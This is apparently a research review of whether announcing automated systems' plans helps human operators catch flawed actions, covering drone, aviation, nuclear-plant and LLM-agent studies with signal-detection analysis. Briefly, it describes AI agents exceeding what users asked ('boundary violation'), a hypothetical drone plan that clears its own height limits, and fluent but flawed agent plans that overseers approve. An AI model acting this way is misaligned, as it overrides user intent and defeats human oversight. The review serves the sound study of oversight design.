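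For the drone, "Thin cables may not show up in this light" would therefore be more useful than "60% sure that the left side is clear". Both should make the operator more careful, but with the first, the operator also knows what to look for. This is an inference from separate studies, since no experiment described here compared these two kinds of statement directly.

### When more content means more work

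Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase workload, since people have to read and process it, but thought a system could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator. Displays with more information did not increase workload in the three studies in Bhaskara's review that measured it by questionnaire.

Questionnaires may miss some of the effort. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), people guided a convoy while software suggested changes to its route. They rated their workload slightly lower as they saw more of the software's reasoning, but psychophysical measurements did not match these ratings. The basic message recommended a new route, a fuller one added a reason such as dense fog, and the fullest also gave the age of the fog report. The age was ambiguous because an hour-old report might or might not be out of date,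 and the software didn't indicate how much that mattered. People put in more effort and became more complacent when they saw the report's age.

Workload rose clearly in an experiment with speech. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) designed a fishing game to imitate the work of a US Navy aircraft crew. The 45 participants worked with five drones. Three drones reported by voice what they had detected, and the other two took spoken commands. When a drone couldn't carry out a command, some players heard only "Error", others heard the type of error, and others also heard the cause, such as running out of a certain bait. Many of these messages were status reports or explanations rather than announcements, but they competed for attention in the same way.

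Players with the fullest reports had a higher overall workload than those with the shortest (p = 0.014), particularly in mental effort and time pressure. They were no more accurate at catching the right fish and had no better situation awareness. The extra detail had some benefit, because players with the shortest reports used more fishing supplies than the others. Bond and colleagues think the long messages overloaded people, who had to keep listening and wait for a gap before they could give a command. They advise the Navy to keep such reports short or let users choose how much they hear, at least until there is more research.

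More content can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. People who saw the reasons behind the route information used less fuel than those who saw only the basic display. People who also saw predictions of how each choice would affect their resources used more fuel than those with reasons alone. Both fuller displays made people spend longer at each checkpoint.

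By contrast, the fuller display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lowered workload slightly (p = 0.002), led to faster correct decisions, improved overall accuracy and raised trust. The findings may differ because this display saved people work, while the longer messages in Bond's study saved players little. To choose a vehicle, the students had to adjust its travel time, fuel use and visibility for conditions such as rain, and then weigh the results. The fuller display showed the software's calculations as bar charts, so the students could check them instead of doing their own. This fits Chen and colleagues' prediction about calculations, although the two tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

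The same distinction could help designers choose what the drone announces. "Sixty percent battery at the antenna" saves the operator a calculation if they need to know whether the drone can get home, but if the battery is never a concern on such short flights, the message only gives them more to read.

Very short messages can carry more meaning when both sides have agreed in advance what they mean. Koo and colleagues think this is why "Obstacle ahead" worked well. Bond's experiment offers a little indirect support. Players who worded their own commands to the drones fished more accurately (57% against 39%) and made fewer speech errors than players who had to learn fixed phrases. But those messages went from the person to the machine, and the players did not choose the wording of the drones' reports.

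### Speech, text, projected paths and motion

The channel limits how much a message can usefully contain. The three drone messages in the table come to 38 words. Reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take about fifteen seconds, and by then the drone would already be turning. On a screen, the operator could read the first line and skip the rest. But an operator who is watching the drone itself would miss a message on a screen and could still hear a spoken one.

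These are reasons to expect channels to differ, but the experiments above mostly can't test them. Koo's car and Bond's drones used speech throughout. Mercado's displays combined text with graphics, so we can't tell which of the two helped. A fair comparison has to deliver the same content at the same moment through different channels.

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a projected path with motion alone. Eighteen people, sixteen of them women, entered a virtual-reality copy of a university campus where small driverless vehicles moved among pedestrians at up to 10 kilometres an hour. In one condition, people could judge the vehicles only by how they moved. In another, each vehicle also projected its path for the next three seconds onto the ground in cyan. The path made people feel safer (p < 0.001), raised their trust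 (p < 0.001) and lowered their workload (p = 0.023). Without it, many felt they had to guess what the vehicles would do, and one person mistook a vehicle that was giving way for one that had broken down.

The vehicles' ordinary movement was not designed as a signal, so a vehicle that exaggerated its slowing down to show it was giving way might have done better. Yue and colleagues also did not compare the path with speech or text.

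Participants' comments suggest that a projected path is better at showing direction than speed. Eight people said they could tell when a vehicle was turning or going straight with several vehicles around, but seven had trouble recognising when one was slowing or stopping. Six suggested adding a sound for stopping. Workload was lower with a single vehicle than with several (p = 0.009), which suggests that even simple lines on the ground become demanding to follow when there are many.

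Eight pedestrians also felt that people on foot should have priority and that the projected paths intruded on their space. The vehicles were supposed to share the right of way, but a bright line across the pavement can make a vehicle seem to be claiming it.

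## Do announcements help people catch mistakes?

Announcements sometimes help people catch mistakes, but few experiments have tested this directly. In most of the relevant research, a system gave people advice with varying amounts of explanation, and people took the action themselves. Fuller explanations usually made people better at telling good advice from bad, mostly because they rejected good advice less often. They rejected bad advice about as often as before. The few studies in which a system showed what it would do next had mixed results.

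### Higher trust or better judgement?

An operator who reads an announced plan can err by letting a flawed plan go ahead or by stopping a good one. If the announcement only raises trust, the operator will stop fewer plans of both kinds. If it improves the operator's judgement, they will stop more flawed plans, fewer good ones, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, measures these two effects separately.

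Let H be the share of flawed plans that the operator stops, and F the share of good plans that they stop. Then:

sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

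The theory assumes that every plan raises some suspicion in the operator, and that flawed plans raise more on average. The operator stops a plan when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed plans and for good ones, so an operator with a d' of 0 is only guessing. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the operator leans towards letting plans go ahead.

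In a hypothetical case, the inspection drone is working on a mast surrounded by cables and announces 100 turns, 10 of which are flawed. The table shows how its operator might perform at first, and how that would change if fuller announcements only raised trust or if they helped the operator tell flawed turns from sound ones.

| Case | Flawed turns stopped | Good turns stopped | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
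| At first | 6 of 10 (H = 0.60) | 18 of 90 (F = 0.20) | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Only trust rises | 4 of 10 (H = 0.40) | about 8 of 90 (F = 0.09) | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination improves | 8 of 10 (H = 0.80) | about 8 of 90 (F = 0.09) | 2.18 | 0.25 |

When only trust rises, the operator judges turns just as well but needs to be more suspicious before pressing "stop". The operator makes about ten fewer needless stops, but two more turns end in a collision. This is a bad exchange if one collision is worse than five needless stops. Because most turns are good, total mistakes still fall from 22 to about 14, and the percentage of correct decisions rises from 78% to 86%. A researcher who reported only that percentage might call the change an improvement.

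The operator's d' can fall even if their judgement stays the same. If the operator in the first row checked only half of the turns, judged those as well as before, and let the rest pass, H would fall to 0.30 and F to 0.10. As a result, d' would fall from 1.10 to 0.76. Researchers need other evidence, such as eye movements, to tell whether people misjudged a plan or never looked at it.

### Fuller explanations mostly save good advice

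*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the experiment in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles, measured sensitivity and bias. Each student completed 100 missions with each display, receiving good advice on 75 and bad advice on 25. Students using the basic display rejected 72% of the bad advice and about 14% of the good. With the fuller display, which showed the software's calculations, they rejected 73% of the bad advice and 9% of the good. (One of the paper's summaries appears to swap the acceptance rates for the two displays, but the detailed results and statistical tests support these figures.) Students therefore typically caught about 18 of the 25 errors with either display, but they needlessly rejected about seven pieces of good advice with the fuller display, compared with about ten with the basic one.

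Students became better at judging the advice (sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15) but also more willing to accept it (bias towards agreeing rose from 0.25 to 0.39; both p < 0.001). As a result, they rejected about the same share of bad advice as before. If their bias had stayed at 0.25, the gain in sensitivity would have raised that share by about five percentage points. The paper reports bias with the opposite sign because it treats good advice as the signal.

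In the same experiment, the confidence labels mainly changed students' bias. Students rejected 74% of bad advice and 13% of good advice when the software was labeled "somewhat confident", and 64% and 9% when it was labeled "highly confident". Bias rose from 0.23 to 0.53, but sensitivity hardly differed (1.87 and 1.80, p = 0.29). This is close to the invented case in which only trust rises.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with nearly the same task, including the one with confidence labels. Fuller displays raised people's sensitivity, trust and tendency to agree with the software, and helped them make correct decisions faster. The displays did not significantly change the share of bad advice that people rejected. All six experiments came from the same research group, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the result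 holds for this task than that it holds in general.

Two of the six experiments also let people choose between the basic and the fuller display for each mission, but having the choice did not help them catch more errors. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought people who asked for the details would study them more carefully. The 73 students in one experiment asked for them on 39% of missions, and the 88 in the other on 43%. About a fifth of all the students never asked. Students asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus.

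Explanations can also make people worse at judging advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations lowered people's sensitivity, and people rejected a smaller share of the bad advice.

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens that covered both normal operation and automation failures. It reports that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that people also depended on the automation more. But the drone example shows that accuracy and dependence can both rise while people catch fewer errors, so a large gain in accuracy does not show that transparency improves oversight.

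Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency had promising effects when people judged a system's proposals or supervised its work, usually without extra workload. In one experiment, people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones as the system revealed more, which is clear evidence of better judgement. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

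### It matters why people trust the system

*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) reports an experiment in which 32 participants could accept or reject recommendations from a simulated swarm of drones. The researchers varied how reliable the swarm was and how much it revealed. People who trusted the swarm relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. But trust based on reliability was associated with rejecting fewer bad recommendations, and trust based on transparency with rejecting more.

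In signal detection terms, trust based on reliability looks like a change in bias, since people accepted more recommendations, including bad ones. Trust based on transparency looks more like better discrimination, since people can rely on the swarm more and still reject more of its errors only if they accept more of its good recommendations. These are correlations, though, so people who understood the swarm well may have been more likely both to trust it and to notice its errors. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) interpret the result more causally in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*. They say that transparency-based trust increased correct rejections and that reliability-based trust may lead to overtrust or complacency.

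Announcements could build trust in two ways. One operator may trust a drone because it has always turned as announced. Another may check the left side on the camera whenever the drone announces a left turn, and trust the drone because that side has been clear. Both might rate their trust at six out of seven on a questionnaire, even though only the second is looking for cables.

Explanations may also be less useful when software has a good record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted more reliable software more (p < 0.001), but the amount of explanation did not affect trust. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which summarises that experiment, fuller explanations helped people reject bad advice when they knew the software was less reliable. When the software was highly reliable, people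 accepted more bad advice even with fuller explanations, perhaps because they examined the explanations less closely.

This finding complicates Hussein and colleagues' conclusion that transparency is especially necessary when a swarm is highly reliable. They may be right that it is needed, since a person who expects no errors has little other reason to check. But showing people more information does not ensure that they will use it. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the wider problem the "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and to step in when necessary.

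### Complacency, automation bias and overload

Complacency means checking a system's work too little because one expects it to be right. Automation bias means following the system's output instead of using one's own judgement. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a definition from the 1990s that describes the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The terms overlap, and researchers do not always separate them. A complacent drone operator might never open the camera picture, while one with automation bias might open it, see a thin dark line across the flight path, and decide that it can't be a cable because the drone has planned to fly there.

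Complacency lowers the share of actions the operator watches, so improving an announcement's wording won't help unless it also gets the operator to look. Automation bias lowers the share of bad actions the operator recognises, and an announcement that gives a clear reason might help by giving the operator something to compare with the picture.

Wright and colleagues studied both problems in the convoy task, in which software suggested changes to a military route. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, the suggestions were right 66% of the time. People had to reject the rest while communicating with command and watching for threats. Limited information about their surroundings made it harder to judge the suggestions independently.

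*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) combined people's responses with records of their eye movements. The researchers concluded that people who saw none of the software's reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely to have struggled with the amount or type of information. Either problem could lead people to accept bad suggestions. Adding an explanation might help the complacent group, while the overloaded group would need a shorter or clearer one.

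This complicates the same research programme's earlier finding that people became more complacent when they saw the age of a fog report. Operators who accept every suggestion because they are not trying give the same responses as those who accept them because they cannot keep up. Eye movements help distinguish the two, although a long look at a display can mean either careful checking or confusion.

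Seeing a system's recommendation may also make people examine its calculations slightly less. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students the unmanned-vehicle task with and without a recommended vehicle. Two-thirds of the students also saw the system's calculations and had to say on each mission whether these were accurate. These students were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one (p = 0.04).

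The effect was tiny, and recommendations still improved the final decisions. Across all the students, 89% of vehicle choices were correct with a recommendation and 85% without. In the planned comparisons, seeing the calculations improved choices only when the system also made a recommendation, the opposite of what Gegoff and colleagues had expected. Hiding the recommendation would therefore have been a poor way to improve overall performance, even if it encouraged closer checking. It also wouldn't work for announcements, which have to state what the system has decided to do.

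### Trust and compliance are only weakly linked

If compliance (doing what a system advises) followed closely from trust, designers could use trust ratings to estimate how often people would accept bad advice. Pharmer and colleagues tested this link by having students steer a simulated ship away from another vessel. Software recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students could follow the advice or choose another manoeuvre. At the end, they answered questions about the software, including how much they had trusted it to give accurate advice.

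In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Some of the remaining variation could be measurement error, since a few questions at the end of a session measure trust over forty scenarios only crudely.

Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. Changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, however, in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, describe experimental results as contradictory on whether trust explains why people rely more on reliable machines.

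Even a strong link between trust and compliance would not show whether people catch mistakes, because compliance includes following both good and bad advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* points out that people's trust may not predict how well they detect automation failures. In Pharmer's first experiment, students followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the incorrect advice. In the terms used above, H was 0.32 and F was 0.28, which gives a d' of only about 0.1, meaning the students barely distinguished good advice from bad.

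Before the task, Pharmer and colleagues told the students that the software took the rules of navigation into account. In an earlier study, where the software ignored these rules, people followed 66% of the correct turns and 85% of the incorrect ones. The newer group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, as would be expected if they were better at distinguishing between them. But this is only weak evidence that telling students about the rules helped, because the comparison is between separate studies and the researchers changed the software as well as the instructions.

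A second experiment, with 56 students, tested whether it helped to show the software's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The software was now wrong on 8 of its 32 recommended turns. Students who saw the percentages followed more of the incorrect advice than those who didn't (61% compared with 51%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The two groups followed nearly the same share of the correct advice (76% and 75%).

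Students were also less likely to follow advice on harder problems, with compliance falling from 81% on the easiest to 64% on the hardest. They seem to have been responding to the software's errors, which were more frequent on harder problems, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the software more when they were unsure themselves. Compliance fell whether or not students saw the percentages, so people learn at least some of what they know about a system's weaknesses by watching it work.

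### When the system will act by itself

The unmanned-vehicle, convoy, swarm and ship experiments all explained advice and did not announce actions. A student who ignores a recommendation still has to choose a vehicle, but a drone operator who ignores an announcement has let the drone turn. Experiments with advice therefore show how well people recognise a bad plan when they have to judge it, and reveal less about whether they would look at one that could go ahead without them. (Olson and Sarter's experiment with airline pilots, which the next section discusses, comes closer to testing that.)

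Van de Merwe and colleagues sort their 17 studies by what people did. In six, people responded to proposals. In five, they supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only monitored it. The supervision studies are the most relevant to announcements because in some of them the system showed people what it would do next.

One review covers research in which people supervised drones that could display their past, present or projected flight path. The projected path is an announcement, but the display could also show what the drone had already done. People had better situation awareness and lower workload with this information, and there was some evidence that it helped them start evasive manoeuvres sooner. That would increase the share of bad actions they stopped in time. But speed alone doesn't show better judgement, because people who had become quicker to intervene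 in general would also start sooner.

The review also describes a simple robot whose supervisor had to put it back on course whenever it left the track. The robot reported what it had seen and which way it was turning. Adding the purpose of the turn, such as avoiding a collision, did not improve the supervisor's situation awareness. These messages were close to status reports, since they described a turn already under way, and they gave the supervisor little new information about where the robot was going.

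In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. They detected more abnormal conditions and responded faster when the displays showed what the automation was doing with individual components, such as a controller. The most worrying result came from another experiment, in which an automated agent controlled the whole plant during a cold start. Extra displays showed the agent's past, current and remaining actions, which amounts to disclosing its plan. With these displays, operators detected fewer abnormal conditions and checked less of the system's information.

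Operators did not report a higher workload with the extra displays, and their situation awareness did not differ. One possible explanation is that they followed the agent's progress on its own screens instead of checking the plant. The information about individual components had appeared beside those components, so operators could see what the automation was doing and how the plant responded in the same place. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how much of the plant the automation controlled, so they can't show that the position of the information caused the difference. They show only that a detailed list of future actions can come with worse oversight, even among professionals.

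Vogl, Atchley and colleagues recently studied this competition for attention in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tracked the eyes of 24 US Army aviators who were handling several tasks at once, with automation that could take over part of the work when their workload became too high. Some displays showed the automation's state and the reasons for its behaviour, and others didn't. The fuller displays changed where pilots looked, raised their workload (p = 0.002) and made them worse at monitoring the system. Pilots were better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen when they used the simpler displays (p = 0.005).

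The fuller displays did not significantly raise trust either (p = 0.098). Whether pilots could choose when to hand over a task mattered more. When they could, they trusted the automation more and spent less time watching it unnecessarily while it worked. The fuller displays explained the automation's state and reasons, so the experiment does not show how pilots would respond to a short notice of its next action. It does suggest that a longer message could take up some of the attention pilots need to judge whether the action is safe.

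In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system designed to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots worked on other combat tasks during live manoeuvres in which software appeared to fly the aircraft, while the researchers recorded their gaze and head position. The system improved task performance, raised trust and lowered workload. Those gains make it more practical for a pilot to supervise software while doing another job, but they do not show that the pilot would catch a dangerous manoeuvre. Testing that would require an experiment in which the software sometimes plans one.

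## What happens when the announced plan is wrong?

People often let a flawed plan go ahead even when they see it in advance and can stop it. Airline pilots did this in a simulator, as did people using an AI agent for everyday errands. Whether people object depends largely on the kind of flaw. Pilots almost always rejected a route through a thunderstorm, but most people trusted a tidy list of steps that could not complete the task.

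### Wrong goals, wrong methods and wrong steps

Suppose a client wants photographs of the upper antenna on a mast, and an inspection drone shows its operator a plan. The plan may have the wrong goal, or the right goal and a bad way of reaching it. It may also leave out a step or add one that nobody wanted.

| Flaw | What the drone announces | What the operator needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | "Photographing the lower antenna" | The client's instructions |
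| Wrong way to reach the right goal | "Turning left around the mast to the upper antenna", where a cable hangs | A view of the left side |
| Omitted step | "Fly to the upper antenna, return to the field", with no photographs | Their own list of what the job requires |
| Added step | "Land in the car park instead. Clear all height limits." | A careful reading to the end, and an idea of what the height limits were for |

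*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) similarly divides pilots' conflicts with cockpit automation into two types. In a goal conflict, an instruction clashes with other limits on the flight or is impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

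AI agents can add steps too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, includes "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user asked. It also describes how an agent can carry an error through several actions without exposing it.

### Pilots approved changes they did not expect

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (air traffic control's instructions about altitude, speed and route). The pilots could disallow what the automation proposed, an arrangement called management by consent. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a clearance inappropriately. The experiment also varied time pressure and whether the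 display used text or graphics.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed actions go ahead. They did worse with implementation conflicts than with goal conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. They could withhold consent to stop a flawed plan only if they recognised the flaw.

Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback and pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do. A pilot who expects the aircraft to slow down at a certain point can check whether it does. But a pilot has no reason to check for an extra action they didn't expect, so the display has to draw their attention to it.

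*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the flight management computer on a 757 deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot selects a different landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to follow those limits. Pilots often missed the deletion because they did not check for it.

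Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened one page that contained the evidence of an error still missed it. Olson attributes this to the page's cluttered layout, which was full of similar-looking numbers.

Pilots whose system automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, their responses were late or misdirected. Some presumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to troubleshoot it, although it was following the clearance.

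*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this research, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection. The first result makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is surprising if distrust makes people check more. Perhaps pilots who found the automation hard to predict both trusted it less and had more trouble spotting its errors.

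### Some flaws are easier to see on a map

An earlier experiment shows how much the kind of flaw and the display can matter. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested nine airline pilots on simulated descents into airports in the north-eastern United States. Each descent included five clearance changes, two of which the pilot should have rejected. One sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other had a routing error, such as directing the aircraft to a runway its destination did not have.

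Pilots detected 96% of the 83 weather errors but only 55% of the 52 routing errors. Hahn and Hansman excluded another 28 routing errors from the analysis because these errors turned out to be ambiguous. They required the aircraft to fly in an apparently illogical direction, but controllers often give such instructions to space out traffic, and one pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

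The pilots received clearances by voice, as text, or as a new route on a map that also showed the weather. They detected 91% of all errors with the map, 78% with text and 76% by voice, though there were too few errors to rule out chance. The map more clearly helped pilots detect errors sooner. With the map, they caught every weather error as soon as the clearance arrived, compared with 52% with text and 56% by voice. They found most of the remaining weather errors later, while reading back the clearance or programming the computer.

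An operator can easily see that a planned route crosses a storm when both are on the same map. For the drone, drawing the planned turn over the camera picture would make a visible cable easier to spot. It would be less help in noticing an omitted photograph, and no help with a cable too thin to show up in the picture.

Automatic loading seemed to help in this experiment, but it had hindered Olson's pilots. Hahn and Hansman's pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer loaded the clearance and 42% when they typed it in. The difference was not statistically significant, and the simulator's keyboard differed from the one in a real aircraft. Hahn and Hansman suggest that automatic loading gave pilots more time to think about the overall route. Noticing the impossible descent in Olson's example required knowing the current altitude, which pilots may follow less closely when they don't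 enter instructions themselves. Both findings could therefore be right if automatic loading helps people judge the general direction of a plan but makes them less aware of details.

Pilots in Hahn and Hansman's study faced an error in two out of every five clearances. That probably kept them alert, so people who rarely see a flawed plan may be worse at noticing one.

### An AI agent that shows its plan first

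*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people who received a complete plan before an AI agent carried it out. The 248 participants, recruited online, used the agent for six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model by 2026 standards. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

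He and colleagues divided participants into four groups:

- 63 people could neither edit the plan nor intervene while the agent carried it out.
- 64 could not edit the plan, but they reviewed each action and could approve it, give feedback, or specify a different one.
- 61 could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, but could not intervene afterwards.
- 60 could do both.

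For each task, participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. Participants scored 1 for calibrated trust if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored trust in the execution in a similar way, based on whether the result was correct.

Average calibrated trust in the plan was about 0.5 in all four groups. Someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.5, because three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. Task averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones.

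The next table shows the share of people who trusted the original plans. I calculated the shares from the published group averages, combining the two groups that could not edit the plans (127 people in total). The last column covers only the group that could not intervene at all.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Puts both in one main step, so the agent carries out only the first | 84% | 0% |
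| Credit card payment | Omits looking up the full card number | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair | Adds a final step that matches none of the agent's tools | 94% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 95% | 95% |
| Return flight | None | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

These people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (their signal detection sensitivity was close to zero). Across the whole study, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056. He et al. report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust, but this is largely a result of how calibrated trust is scored. People who trust nearly every plan will be scored as calibrated on the good plans and miscalibrated on the bad ones, even if they can't tell which is which.

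The last column shows another problem with the score. Participants judged whether a plan could produce a correct outcome, and some flawed plans did. According to the paper's appendix, the missing card number prevented the agent from completing the payment task correctly, yet in the results the agent succeeded 78% of the time without help. Someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome but scored 0. In the trip task, by contrast, people scored 1 for trusting a sound plan that the agent then carried out badly.

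The currency task therefore gives the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, since 84% of people trusted a plan that never worked. Even there, the flaw was hard to see, because the plan mentioned both transactions. Only someone who remembered from the tutorial that each main step became a single action would know that the agent would skip the second. All three flawed plans were also for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so any difference between the results for sound and flawed plans may partly reflect the kind of task.

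### Editing the plan and approving each action

Letting people edit the plans did not reliably help. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, depending on the group, and the share of correct results from zero to 10% or 13%. But it lowered the quality of four other plans, including all three sound ones. In the alarm task, quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and 4.8 in the two editing groups. The share of correct results also fell, from 95% and 89% in the groups without editing to 75% and 82%.

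Editing a sound plan that already has the top rating can only lower its rating or leave it unchanged. This matters because people had trouble telling which plans were flawed. Editing did not improve calibrated trust on any task, and it worsened it on the alarm task. Some people may have trusted plans that their own edits had made worse.

Reviewing each action significantly improved results only in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could intervene got a correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could not. Among people who could also edit the plan, the rates were 22% with intervention and 3% without. Even with intervention, more than three quarters of the trips went wrong, although people could check the agent's choice against the request before approving it.

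In the currency task, reviewing actions did not help people who could not edit the plan, and none of them got a correct result. The agent never proposed the second transaction, so they had nothing to reject, and they could not add a step once execution had begun. Approving actions one at a time can stop a wrong action, but it does little about a missing one unless people can also change the plan.

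Involvement also had drawbacks. It increased several kinds of mental load and made people less confident about the stage they took part in. Lower confidence may have been appropriate, since only about half of all results were correct. On average, people with both kinds of control got 56% of results right, nearly the same as the 54% for people with neither.

### Why a plausible plan is hard to reject

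He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible, with a clear structure and most of the requirements covered. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". The experiment did not compare plausible plans with clumsy ones, so this is an interpretation, but research on other AI output supports it. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that studies have found people treat a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

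The fact that a plan looks right is useful evidence that it is sound only if flawed plans look right less often than sound ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans from the drone are flawed, and 81 of the 90 sound plans look fine on a quick reading. If only two of the flawed plans also look fine, then a plan that looks fine has a 2 in 83 chance of being flawed, or about 2%. If eight of them look fine, the chance is 8 in 89, or about 9%, barely below the 10% the operator could have assumed without reading the plan. In that case, the operator has learned almost nothing from reading it but may feel that they have checked it.

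Language models make a flawed plan harder to spot because they can write it as neatly as a sound one. When a human colleague's plan is rushed or confused, the writing often shows it. The wording of an AI agent's plan may not reveal its flaws, so people have to check the content.

Judging whether a plan is right takes knowledge that the plan may not provide. Olson cites an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that didn't account for where bad weather was heading. To reject such a suggestion, a pilot has to think of the weather independently. People may also assume that the planner knows something they don't. Hahn and Hansman suggest that routing errors were hard to detect partly because controllers often work with constraints that crews can't see. A strange instruction could be a mistake or a sensible response to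 traffic elsewhere.

People reject flawed plans more often when they have to work out the answer themselves. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave 48 people who were writing their own plans a suggested plan from GPT-4 (*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2023). Only three wrongly accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of them submitted it. In an earlier version of the study, which used a weaker model, four of 22 people thought the suggestion was correct. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been right, so three in 48 is not a true error rate, and the study tested suggestions rather than announcements. Someone who is writing a plan already has their own idea of the necessary steps and can compare the suggestion with it, whereas He's participants could move on without making that comparison.

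People can also spot errors more easily when they can check the whole plan from the information in front of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, but a patient reader could find the error by following the robot from room to room. People judged 76% of these plans correctly, well above the 50% they could expect from guessing.

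With an explanation of the outcome, people judged 88% correctly (p = 0.020). But they learned from the explanation whether the plan was right or wrong before they decided, for example that it was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball. It is therefore surprising that the figure was not close to 100%. The improvement shows that people can use a correct verdict, but a system that could reliably produce one would not need to announce the flawed plan.

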